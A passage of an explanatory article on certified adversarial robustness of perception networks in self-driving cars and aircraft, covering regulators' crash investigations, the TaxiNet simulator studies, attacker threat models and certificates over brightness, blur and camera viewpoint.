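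Training for robustness made this problem worse. On the automatically generated images with perturbation size 0.4 that people had relabeled, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 51% of the time. A network called Binary-ABS, which kept 60% accuracy under conventional attacks of that size, agreed only 8% of the time. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) later found that training on both kinds of adversarial example together gives fairly high resistance to both. It used human labels because the earlier generation algorithm did not determine the new labels correctly.

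These results also weaken the argument based on distances between classes. A ball of radius 0.4 around an MNIST training image contains no training image of another class, but it can contain an image that people read as a different digit. MNIST's digits are centred and straightened, and the dataset lacks many images that a person could still label.

The same effect appears on CIFAR-10 at a much smaller radius. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best network at an L∞ radius of 8/255, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of those 2,629 images. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. The other 61% showed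 no clear object.

Three raters from one team are a small sample, but they were on average 25 percentage points more accurate on the unaltered versions, so the attack probably caused most of their errors. 8/255 is a standard radius for certificates, and a network could score 100% at that radius only by keeping labels that no longer fit about 7% of the attacked test images.

For large objects in larger photographs, the certified radii are still usually too small to include changes that would alter the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues needed an L2 change of 19 to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, and *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used changes of up to 30 to alter what people saw.

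Small objects are different, because a small L2 change can cover them completely. Suppose a distant pedestrian fills 4 by 8 pixels and differs from the background by 0.05 in each colour value. Adding the pedestrian to an image of the clear road changes 96 values by 0.05, which is an L2 change of 0.49, just under 127/255. A certificate of that radius for the clear-road image would prove that the network still outputs "clear road" when the pedestrian appears.

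### An overturned lorry labelled "road"

A wrong prediction can be certified as robust even when nobody has tampered with the image. Suppose a network classifies the area ahead of a car as "road", "car", "lorry" or "pedestrian", and its training images show only upright lorries. An overturned lorry lies across the lane with its flat grey roof towards the camera. The network relies on wheels and windscreens to recognise lorries, but these are out of view, and the roof resembles asphalt. The network gives "road" a score of 2.1 and "lorry" a score of 1.3.

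If the network's Lipschitz constant is 1, the certified L2 radius is (2.1 − 1.3)/√2, or about 0.57. The certificate is valid, and every image within this distance also gets the label "road". Nearly all of those images still show the overturned lorry, so the network provably makes the same mistake on them.

The calculation uses the scores and the Lipschitz constant, and neither indicates whether the training data contained anything similar. An empty road with the same two scores would get an identical certificate. An unfamiliar object can also produce a wide margin, and therefore a large certified radius. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) notes that neural networks often make highly overconfident predictions on data unlike their training data. Verified robust accuracy would reveal the problem only if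 the test set included overturned lorries.

### What abstention adds

A network can be allowed to abstain when its certificate fails. This removes unstable predictions, some of which are wrong. When Cohen and colleagues' classifier used 100 noisy copies of each image, it would have mislabelled most of the images on which it abstained. The overturned lorry would still pass the check, however, because its label is stable.

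Engineers could require a larger radius, but they would also reject some correct labels. At the extreme, *Playing it Safe* (2019) notes that a model that abstains on every input cannot be fooled but is useless. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that in two-class problems, gaining robustness by abstaining always reduces performance on unaltered inputs, whatever rule decides when to abstain.

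A well-chosen rule for abstaining can limit that drawback. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) let a CIFAR-10 classifier abstain on the 2% of test images with the most uncertain labels. Accuracy under attack on the remaining images rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% that a perfect choice of images would have given.

*Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy* finds that robust training often produces networks whose predictions are both robust and wrong on many inputs, which creates "a false sense of safety". It proposes training the network to be robust only where it is accurate, so that a failed robustness check signals a likely error. This training needs correct labels, so the network learns the link between robustness and accuracy from its training images. If those images include no overturned lorries, the network could still give one a stable wrong label.

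Attackers can also exploit abstention. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can make the check fail to reduce the model's usefulness. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) demonstrates this with backdoors, hidden triggers planted during training that make the certifier abstain. Whatever takes over when the network abstains must therefore be able to handle the full task, not only occasional hard cases.

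Detecting attacked images is also not much easier in principle than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a robust detector for attacks up to size ε can be turned into a robust classifier for attacks up to ε/2. Given an attacked image, the classifier searches within ε/2 for any image that the detector accepts and uses that image's label. The original is within ε/2, so the search can succeed. Any image it finds is at most ε from the original, so the detector would have rejected it if its label were wrong. The search is far too slow to run in practice, but the proof can be used to check published claims. For 12 of 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known, which suggests that the claims were too optimistic.

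### Certified detection of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector addresses the lorry case more directly. It scores how much an input differs from the training data and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) showed in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* that tiny changes to familiar or unfamiliar images easily fool common detectors, so researchers began to certify the detectors too. Such a certificate can prove that the detector flags an unfamiliar image and every altered version of it within a pixel-norm ball.

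Meinke and colleagues built a classifier that combines provable out-of-distribution detection with high accuracy on unaltered images, and provably avoids the extreme confidence that standard networks can show on inputs very far from their training data. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) certifies detection within an L2 ball for any network design, without extra training.

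If the detector flags the overturned lorry, a certificate of this kind guarantees that no change within the radius can hide it. But there is no detection to certify if the detector mistakes the lorry for ordinary road. Engineers still have to test whether the detector recognises unfamiliar objects, and they can test only the ones they think to include.

Some certificates for detectors limit only false alarms, so they can hold while the detector misses almost every unfamiliar input. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested a detector called WARDEN by moving each unfamiliar input towards its nearest familiar neighbour, measured by the features the detector uses. WARDEN caught 61.5% of the unfamiliar inputs without this shift, 21.6% after a shift of a quarter of the way, 4.1% at halfway and 0.4% at three quarters. The certificates held in all 360 runs, and the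 average false alarm rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%. An overturned lorry whose roof produces nearly the same features as asphalt would be hard to catch for the same reason, even if nobody had disguised it.

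## The argument that real errors come from other causes

The invented example of the overturned lorry illustrates the common objection that certificates cover tiny changes in pixel values, which have little to do with the perception errors that hurt people. The objection has four premises.

1. Harmful perception errors come from poor light, blocked views and unfamiliar objects.
2. These causes change an image by far more than a certified radius allows.
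3. Making a network robust inside the ball does little for its accuracy outside it.
4. Attackers have no reason to stay inside the ball.

If all four premises are true, a pixel-norm certificate is weak evidence that a vehicle is safe. The earlier arithmetic for brightness changes, covered patches and one-pixel shifts supports the second premise for current radii. Support for the other three depends on crash investigations, experiments and assumptions about attackers.

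### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating since October 2024 how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) driver-assistance system performs in poor visibility. FSD requires driver supervision and uses only cameras to detect the road, vehicles and pedestrians. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase of the investigation, lists nine crashes that killed one person and injured another.

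Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later version of the software might have made a difference in three of the nine listed crashes.

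NHTSA describes these results as concerns, not a final finding. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an "engineering analysis", which Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls the agency's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA was still collecting evidence in July. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asks Tesla two questions that a certified radius would not answer: how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise that something is obscuring its view.

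The Tesla crashes show that poor visibility can cause harmful errors, but not what share of all harmful errors it causes. NHTSA selected them because visibility was poor, and it believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The alleged defect is the failure to detect that the view has deteriorated and to warn the driver, which is narrower than missing an object. When the sun shines straight into a lens, the image may not contain enough information for any network to find the car ahead, so the vehicle has to detect the problem and respond to it.

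### Failures of recognition and failures of judgement

Unfamiliar or unusual scenes have caused problems for Waymo's driverless taxis. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) describes a recall of nearly 3,900 vehicles after more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona. The cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs, drove past them and entered freeway construction zones, including lanes where work was under way.

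Perception may only partly explain the defect. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A car that sees the cones and drives between them to avoid a lorry has made a planning error, which a better perception network, certified or not, would not necessarily prevent.

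Another Waymo recall concerns a failure after detection. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road may detect a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross, then slow down but not stop.

Crashes into stationary vehicles can also look like perception failures. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines two fatal ones, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a Ford using the company's hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles from behind at highway speed. The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash, according to the NTSB, was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol and because of distraction that stemmed from relying too much on the system. The driver was also going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone,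 and the NTSB criticised Ford for a design that permitted this.

None of these official accounts lists a tiny pixel change as a cause, but that is only limited evidence that such changes played no part. An investigator who finds that a system missed a vehicle in glare has little reason to look for another explanation. To test whether the network was also unstable, someone would have to alter the recorded frames slightly and run the network on them again. A system that "lost track of" a vehicle in glare might also have made the kind of frame-to-frame error found in the earlier video tests, but NHTSA does not describe the cause in enough detail to tell.

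The cases therefore support a modest version of the premise: light and unfamiliar scenes cause some harmful perception errors, and some other failures of automated vehicles are not perception errors. The cases do not show that small changes never matter.

### Why Boeing's taxiing network left the runway

In a simulator, researchers can change one condition and hold the rest fixed, so they can separate causes that a crash investigation cannot. All of the failures in the TaxiNet trials described earlier came from the network's estimates. Fremont and colleagues worked out what had made those estimates wrong by varying the aircraft's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Boeing had not told the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they did not know where to expect gaps.

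The aircraft followed the centre line well in the late morning but consistently failed to do so in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered completely off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along it, where an intersection with another runway hides both the centre line and the edge markings.

At 8 am the network did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Brightness could not be the reason, because the network did very well at noon. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow, which clouds make much fainter, enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. They ran new simulations without clouds, changing only the time of day. When they repeated these with the simulator's shadows switched off, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

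A visible change does not always do harm, however. The researchers first placed an artificial tyre mark on the runway, but dropped it from the study because it made almost no difference to the network. The tyre mark and the shadow are both dark shapes on the ground, and both lie far outside any certified ball, yet only the shadow caused failures. The engineers could not have worked out which of the two to worry about from the size of the change in a pixel norm.

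Knowing the causes helped them improve the network. They retrained it on the same number of images, but drew the images from a wide range of positions, times and weather.

| Version of the network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
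| Retrained with extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version still drifted several metres from the line at the crossing, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. As a shortcut, the researchers took the network that scored 82% and trained it further with added pictures of the crossing, but its score fell to 73%. They consider even a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was only a prototype.

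All of the improvement came from choosing better training images, without any training against small pixel changes. Fremont and colleagues stress that the failures they found could easily arise in the real world, "unlike pixel-level adversarial examples". But they did not search for pixel-level failures, so their results cannot show which kind is more common. A network that a shadow can mislead might also be vulnerable to small pixel changes.

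### Robust networks on new photographs

Certificates would still help with shadows and fog if networks that resist small changes also coped better with large natural ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise, simulated fog and attacks within L∞ radii of up to 2/255. Others used unmodified pictures that differed from the original test set, such as those in ImageNetV2, a new collection of ImageNet-style photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

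A more accurate network usually does better on any test, so a raw comparison can mistake accuracy for robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a trend to ordinary networks and measured how far each other network lay above or below it:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the network's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the new images. β gives the accuracy expected on the new images from an ordinary network with the same standard score. Suppose ordinary networks that score 70% on the standard test usually score 58% on the new images. A network that scores 70% and 61% then has a ρ of 3 percentage points. A second measure, τ, compares the same network's accuracy on the new images with and without robustness training. A useful method should make both ρ and τ positive, because a network can have a positive ρ simply by getting much worse on the standard test.

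Networks' standard scores explained essentially all of the variation in their scores on the new photographs in ImageNetV2 and 95% of it in ObjectNet. Most methods meant to improve robustness left networks on or near this trend. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections, but even that was unreliable. One network trained on pictures from 11,000 classes scored 2.1 points above the trend, while another trained on 300 million images fell slightly below it. Robustness to synthetic changes at best weakly predicted robustness to natural ones.

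Results on video were different. Taori and colleagues used the two sets of similar video frames described earlier and scored each network on the frame it handled worst among those near a chosen frame. Networks trained to resist pixel-norm attacks averaged 6.7 points above the trend in the first set and 4.9 points above it in the second. Resistance to small artificial changes thus carried over to the most similar kind of natural change. But among networks of the common ResNet50 design, robustness training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points in the first set and 0.7 points in the second.

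A carmaker that replaced an ordinary network with one trained for robustness would therefore get more consistent answers from frame to frame, but more errors on the hardest frames. Later networks may offer a better trade-off, since clean and certified accuracy have both risen since 2020. The experiment also measured accuracy rather than certificates. It weakens the claim that robustness training generally solves distribution shift, but is consistent with a smaller benefit on images close to familiar ones.

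### Why noise and fog behave differently

Random noise is the natural disturbance most closely related to robustness to small changes. Randomized smoothing already exposes a network to far stronger noise than a camera produces. Adding camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to smoothing noise with σ = 0.25 gives a total standard deviation of √(0.25² + 0.01²), or 0.2502, so the vote should barely change. The way the classifier works makes this likely, but the certificate does not prove it.

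For other networks, the connection depends on the shape of the boundary between labels. Suppose the boundary is flat and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the label of 1% of copies. The boundary is then 2.33 standard deviations away, at a distance of 0.23. If training increases that distance to 0.5, or five standard deviations, the error rate in the same noise falls to about three in ten million. With a flat boundary, the distance to the nearest error determines the error rate in a given level of noise, so improving either improves the other.

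Gilmer and colleagues describe a related theorem about ordinary test errors. They report that even a small error rate on one artificial, high-dimensional dataset implies that typical inputs are close to an error. An attacker could reliably find such errors even when the network was wrong on fewer than one in 100 million test inputs. The only way to move the errors farther from typical inputs on that dataset was to make far fewer of them. Gilmer and colleagues add that nobody had shown an equally tight relation between error rate and distance to the nearest error for photographs.

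Fog, glare and exposure changes differ from random noise because they shift many pixels in the same direction at once. In a 224 × 224 colour image, brightening every value by 0.05 has the same L2 size, about 19.4, as noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise typically moves the image only about 0.05 towards a flat decision boundary. Brightening moves the image 19.4 in one fixed direction, so if even 2.6% of that movement is towards the boundary, the image gets about 0.5 closer.

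A network can therefore have a certified radius of 0.5, make almost no errors in noise, and still change its answer when the whole scene gets slightly brighter. The certificate doesn't show whether this will happen. Engineers have to test the network in fog and glare, or use proofs that cover a range of brightness instead of a pixel norm.

### Stability in unfamiliar surroundings

Robustness could also carry over in a different sense, with a network becoming less accurate in a new town but staying just as resistant to small changes there. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on several kinds of image and tested them on a kind left out of training. Their datasets included PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same types of object, and TerraIncognita, which has pictures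 from wildlife cameras in different places.

They first trained networks on a mixture of unaltered and attacked images and measured accuracy under a strong attack at an L∞ radius of 2/255. The last column below is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. Each cell gives the figure for familiar kinds of image first, then the figure for the unseen kind.

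| Collection | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 82% → 75% |
| OfficeHome | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 73% → 65% |
| VLCS | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 74% → 68% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 74% → 14% |

In the first three collections, accuracy under attack fell mostly because ordinary accuracy fell. When the network still recognised an object in the new kind of image, its answer was nearly as hard to overturn as before. In TerraIncognita, both accuracy and resistance to attack collapsed. This exception is worrying for vehicles because moving a camera to a new place is arguably closer to driving than switching from photographs to cartoons.

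Alhamoud and colleagues then used randomized smoothing and found that certified robustness also carries over to unseen kinds of image, both for pixel changes and for deformations such as rotation and scaling. How well it carries over does not closely track how similar the new images look to the old ones. Engineers therefore could not predict whether certificates would remain common in a second city by comparing how the two cities look. They would have to run the certifier on images from the second city. Those images would not need correct labels if the engineers only wanted to know how often predictions are stable.

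Training against attacks made models more stable, but it lowered their clean accuracy on unseen images by 5 to 17 points compared with ordinary training. In all four collections, this loss was larger than the loss on familiar images. In a medical test in the same study, however, it improved robustness on new data with little loss of accuracy.

The third premise is therefore right about accuracy and partly wrong about stability. Resistance to small changes often persists in new surroundings, but it does not help the network recognise what is there or make a wrong label any safer.

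### The knocked-over stop sign

The case for certificates might rest on the threat from attackers rather than from weather. An attacker looks for a network's weakest point, so average performance is irrelevant, and a guarantee against every change of a given size seems suited to that threat. Gilmer and colleagues reply that few attackers would choose the kind of attack the guarantee covers.

Suppose an attacker wants self-driving cars to run through a particular junction. Making a subtle pattern for the stop sign takes expertise, and the pattern may not work on the network inside the car. It also has to keep working as the light, angle and distance change. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of a different sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over works against every network, in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Even the altered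 stop signs that researchers had built by 2018 had conspicuous changes.

Road signs can be missing or misleading without an attacker. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A car needs safeguards for all of these cases, and those safeguards can also protect against a misread sign.

Gilmer and colleagues argue more broadly that attackers usually don't need to hide their changes, although secrecy can help them avoid blame or repeat an attack for longer. A spammer can send any picture that still delivers the advertisement. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop or frame the video, since viewers will put up with it. Someone who steals a phone can show its camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attacker could succeed only with a change that people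 cannot detect, and in 2018 they found no convincing example.

An experiment on handwritten digits showed that a network can resist small pixel changes and still fail under other changes. Researchers tested the best defended network of the time, which had withstood all attempts to break it within an L∞ radius of 0.3. When they left each digit intact and altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, the network's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It required no information about the network and took a median of six tries to cause an error. Proving robustness to stickers and covered areas requires limiting where a change can be instead of how large it is.

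An attacker can also change nothing and wait for an image that the network gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it is more likely to succeed if a defence has lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images. The best certifiable ImageNet network in the earlier comparison mislabels almost four times as many unaltered photographs as a standard classifier, so it would be easier to fool for an attacker who can choose which photograph to submit.

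### How often an attacker has to appear

Ian Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about this in his own section of the paper. He argues that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other networks. Small pixel attacks do well on all three. The one-step attack behind the panda and gibbon example finds an error with very high probability in most undefended networks, although the images it produces are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images.

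Goodfellow proposes to weigh the two kinds of performance by how often an attacker is likely to be present. If a robust network loses a points on unaltered images and gains b points under attack, it does better overall when the share of attacked images is greater than

a / (a + b).

The paper reproduces a published comparison of ImageNet defences in which the most useful defence was worth having only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A competing defence was more robust than the undefended network but was not the best choice at any rate of attack.

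The same rule gives a rough threshold for LipSSD, the detector with bounded layers described earlier, if one treats average precision like accuracy. On road scenes, LipSSD lost 3.0 points on unaltered images and gained 42.9 under the attack that displaces boxes, so the threshold is 6.5%. On the runway images, it lost 0.3 points and gained 18.7, so the threshold is 1.6%. On Pascal VOC, with a larger attack, the threshold is 42%.

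Attackers don't alter 6.5% of camera frames on any ordinary road. But the formula counts every error equally, and an attacker can choose the moment when an error does the most damage. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, b counts 100 times as much and the threshold for road scenes falls from 6.5% to 0.07%. The answer then depends mostly on how often people will attack vehicles with small pixel changes and how much worse the resulting errors would be, and nobody has measured either.

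### Is small-change robustness a minimal requirement?

The claim by Mangal and colleagues that resistance to small changes is a minimal requirement is appealing because an attacker who can make any change can also make a small one. If a small change can fool the network, the network is not secure against that attacker, whatever else it can withstand.

This logic holds for an attacker who controls the pixel values, for example by inserting data between the camera and the processor, but not for someone at the roadside with paint and tape. A certified ball includes images in which thousands of pixels, in the sky and on the road as well as on the sign, each change by their own precise amount. Paint and tape cannot produce most of those images, but they can make large changes to a small area, which lie outside the ball. Robustness in the ball is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary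 to protect against this attacker.

An attacker with access to the data cable could make small changes to the image, but could also replace the whole image with a picture of an empty road. A certificate would then be valid for the false picture. Preventing this attack requires protecting the cable, for example by checking that the data came from the camera. The attacker would do best with small changes only if a person or another system was comparing the images with the scene and would notice a larger change.

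"Minimal requirement" can also mean either that a network must be robust or that its robustness must be proven. The second is much more demanding, because a network may be robust even where a certifier finds no proof, as the earlier CIFAR-10 example suggests. The case for requiring a proof has to rest on the danger that a future attack will succeed where today's attacks fail.

A vehicle can be safe even if its network is not robust, as long as something else prevents the network's errors from becoming hazards. Even with TaxiNet's poor network, an aircraft could have stayed on the runway if it had an accurate independent measurement of its position and a reliable rule for choosing that measurement over the camera's estimate. A car can slow down at a junction that its map marks as a stop, even if it fails to detect the sign.

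The four premises justify concluding that a high certified score is not evidence that a car will cope with glare, roadworks or a missing sign, and that engineers who have to choose between a larger radius and better results in those conditions have good reason to choose the better results. It does not follow that sensitivity to small changes is harmless, since nearly identical video frames can also produce errors.

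That sensitivity matters less when the vehicle also has an independent sensor or a trustworthy map, because an unstable camera network may then cause only some unnecessary braking. FSD detects the vehicle ahead with cameras alone, so the driver is the remaining safeguard. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system warned the driver too late or not at all.

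## Certificates for changes of light, blur, angle and covered areas

Glare, shadows and camera rotation change an image by far more than current pixel-norm certificates allow. A physical-parameter certificate instead proves that a network's output stays the same over a range of brightness, blur, rotation or camera position.

### Images as functions of a few parameters

The construction has three steps.

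1. Write the altered image as a function of the original image and a few numbers, the parameters.
2. Give each parameter an interval, such as a camera angle between 0 and 5 degrees.
3. Bound the set of images that these intervals produce, and pass the bounds through the network. If the function is simple enough, engineers can attach it to the front of the network as an extra layer, and the certifier then treats the parameters as the input.

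A change in contrast and brightness turns each pixel value x into x′ = a·x + b, where a sets the contrast and b the brightness. Suppose a tiny network takes a two-pixel image and detects the edge of a lane marking when the first pixel, x1, is more than 0.1 brighter than the second, x2. Its margin is x1 − x2 − 0.1. Let the image be (0.6, 0.4), with a ranging from 0.8 to 1.2 and b from −0.1 to 0.1.

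- The first pixel becomes 0.6a + b, which lies between 0.38 and 0.82.
- The second becomes 0.4a + b, which lies between 0.22 and 0.58.
- The margin becomes (0.6a + b) − (0.4a + b) − 0.1 = 0.2a − 0.1. Its minimum is 0.06, so the network reports the edge for every allowed contrast and brightness.

The smallest L∞ ball around the original image that contains all these altered images has a radius of 0.22. This ball also contains the image (0.38, 0.62), where the margin is −0.34. No ball with a radius of 0.05 or more can be certified, although the network still classifies the image correctly under brightness and contrast changes more than four times that size.

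The set of altered images is a thin parallelogram with an area of 0.016, about a twelfth of the ball's 0.194. The difference is far greater for real images, because changing brightness and contrast still gives a two-dimensional set, while the ball around a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 dimensions.

Interval bound propagation loses this advantage because it would subtract the second pixel's maximum brightness, 0.58, from the first pixel's minimum, 0.38. Linear relaxation keeps the advantage because it expresses both pixels in terms of the same a and b.

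The formula also has to match the camera, which cannot store a pixel value above 1. With a = 1.2 and b = 0, the image (1, 0.85) becomes (1, 1) and the edge disappears. Without this limit, the formula gives (1.2, 1.02), and the edge seems to remain. A proof that leaves out the limit would therefore be wrong about strong light, where the limit has the most effect. Two ReLU steps per pixel are enough to add it.

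Ranges in published proofs can be narrow. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) verifies networks that locate an object from points on it, for contrast changes of 1% and brightness changes of 2/255. That brightness change is about 0.008, which is less than the 0.03 change that a person would hardly notice. Larger ranges took longer to verify.

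### Blur and signal strength

Some blurs have so few settings that a program can try them all. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) considers filters that replace each pixel with, for example, the average of a square around it. The side of the square is a whole number of pixels, so a 224 × 224 image has only 223 blurred versions. Running the network on each version shows whether any of them changes the prediction, so there is no need to compute bounds on the network's output.

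Certifying robustness to blur that varies continuously requires bounds. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio consider box blur, sharpening and camera shake, and make the filter's weights change linearly with the strength of the effect. For example, if a pixel of 0.8 has neighbours of 0.2 and 0.5, full blur changes it to their average, 0.5, and blur of strength t changes it to 0.8 − 0.3t. Because every pixel is a linear function of t, they can express the blur as one extra layer. They also split the range of t into shorter intervals to tighten the bounds, and they certify robustness on standard benchmarks where the earlier method they compare against certifies nothing.

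An industrial example shows how quickly the work grows with the number of parameters. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, studied an airborne wildfire detector from the company Elbit Systems. Its second network receives two small infrared images, taken one after the other, and scores whether a fire has appeared in the later one. The team added a layer that computes

image = background + s × fire pattern,

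and let s range from 1 to 2. They required that a stronger fire never score lower than the same fire at s = 1. The certifier settled all 2,011 cases within five minutes each. It proved the property for 56% and found counterexamples for the other 44%, in which a stronger signal made the network less confident. A lower score might still be high enough to raise the alarm, but an engineer would want to know about this behaviour, and a pixel-norm certificate would not reveal it.

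The blur test varied the fire's horizontal and vertical position within a pixel, the spread of the blur, and the fire's intensity. The score had to stay above the alarm threshold throughout these variations. With a limit of four hours per case, the certifier proved 548 cases, refuted 212 and ran out of time on 1,251. The manufacturer's blur formula was too complicated for the certifier, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it. The network's errors on held-out examples were below the sensor's noise, but they have not yet proved that this holds for every setting.

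### Smoothing over parameters

Randomized smoothing can randomize the parameters of an image change, such as brightness, instead of adding random noise to each pixel. For brightness, the classifier labels many copies of the image, and each label counts as a vote. Each copy is brightened or darkened by a random amount, which is the same for every pixel in that copy. If the amount has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the winning label gets 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the smoothing formula gives a radius of 0.128. This radius is a range of brightness, about 33 grey levels in either direction. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of that size has an L2 norm of about 50, a hundred times the radius of 127/255.

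The proof relies on two changes in a row being equivalent to a single change. For example, brightening an image by 0.05 and then by a random amount is the same as brightening it once by the sum, as long as no pixel reaches its limit. *TSS* (2020) uses the same property for sideways shifts by whole pixels. The property holds if the program fills the empty edge with a reflection of the image, but not if it fills the edge with black.

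Rotations do not combine exactly. Rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 15, because each rotation requires estimating values between pixels. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) bounds the resulting error and treats it as a small L2 change, which ordinary smoothing can handle. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more transformations, but reports lower certified accuracy for pixelation and non-Gaussian blurs than for transformations that combine more exactly.

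### Rotation, viewpoint and homographies

Deterministic proofs for rotation are hard because a pixel's value can rise and fall several times as the angle changes. To compute that value, the program traces the pixel back to a position in the original image, usually between pixels, and takes a weighted average of the four nearest values. This position moves along a curve as the image turns, crossing light and dark areas.

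A row of pixels with values 0, 1 and 0.5 illustrates the difficulty. As the row slides by s pixels, the value at a fixed point rises from 0 to 1 at s = 1, then falls to 0.5 at s = 2. With one straight line above this path and one below it, the smallest possible gap between them has area 1.5. Using two upper lines, s and 1.5 − 0.5s, which follow the path exactly, halves the gap. This gives the certifier a tighter set of images but more constraints to handle.

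A change of viewpoint adds perspective. When a camera views a flat surface from a new position, the resulting change to the image is a homography. It moves a point from (u0, v0) to (u, v), where

u = (H11·u0 + H12·v0 + H13) / (H31·u0 + H32·v0 + H33),

and v has a similar formula with the same denominator. The nine H values come from the camera's movement and its position relative to the surface. Division by the denominator makes points move by different amounts. If a camera sees 60 degrees across 224 pixels, a one-degree sideways turn moves a point at the centre by about 3.4 pixels and one at the edge by about 4.6.

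In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) work out how each pixel's value depends on the camera's movement and then enclose that value between straight lines.

1. They split the range of movement in two, calculate the pixel's value at sample points, and fit a line to the samples in each part. Between the samples, the true value may cross the line.
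2. From the formulas, they calculate the fastest rate at which the gap between line and value can change. This limits how far the value can cross. If the line is safe by 0.02 at two samples 0.1 apart, and the gap changes by at most 0.6 per unit, the value can cross by at most 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.01.
3. They divide the range further until they know the worst crossing closely enough, and move the line by that amount. It is now a valid bound.
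4. They repeat this for every pixel and pass the lines to a certifier called VENUS, which they modified to accept them.

The tests used 100 images from each of three collections and networks from the verification competition. The table gives the percentage of images that the network labelled correctly and for which there is a proof that the label stays the same.

| Camera movement | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Traffic signs |
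|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways), up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
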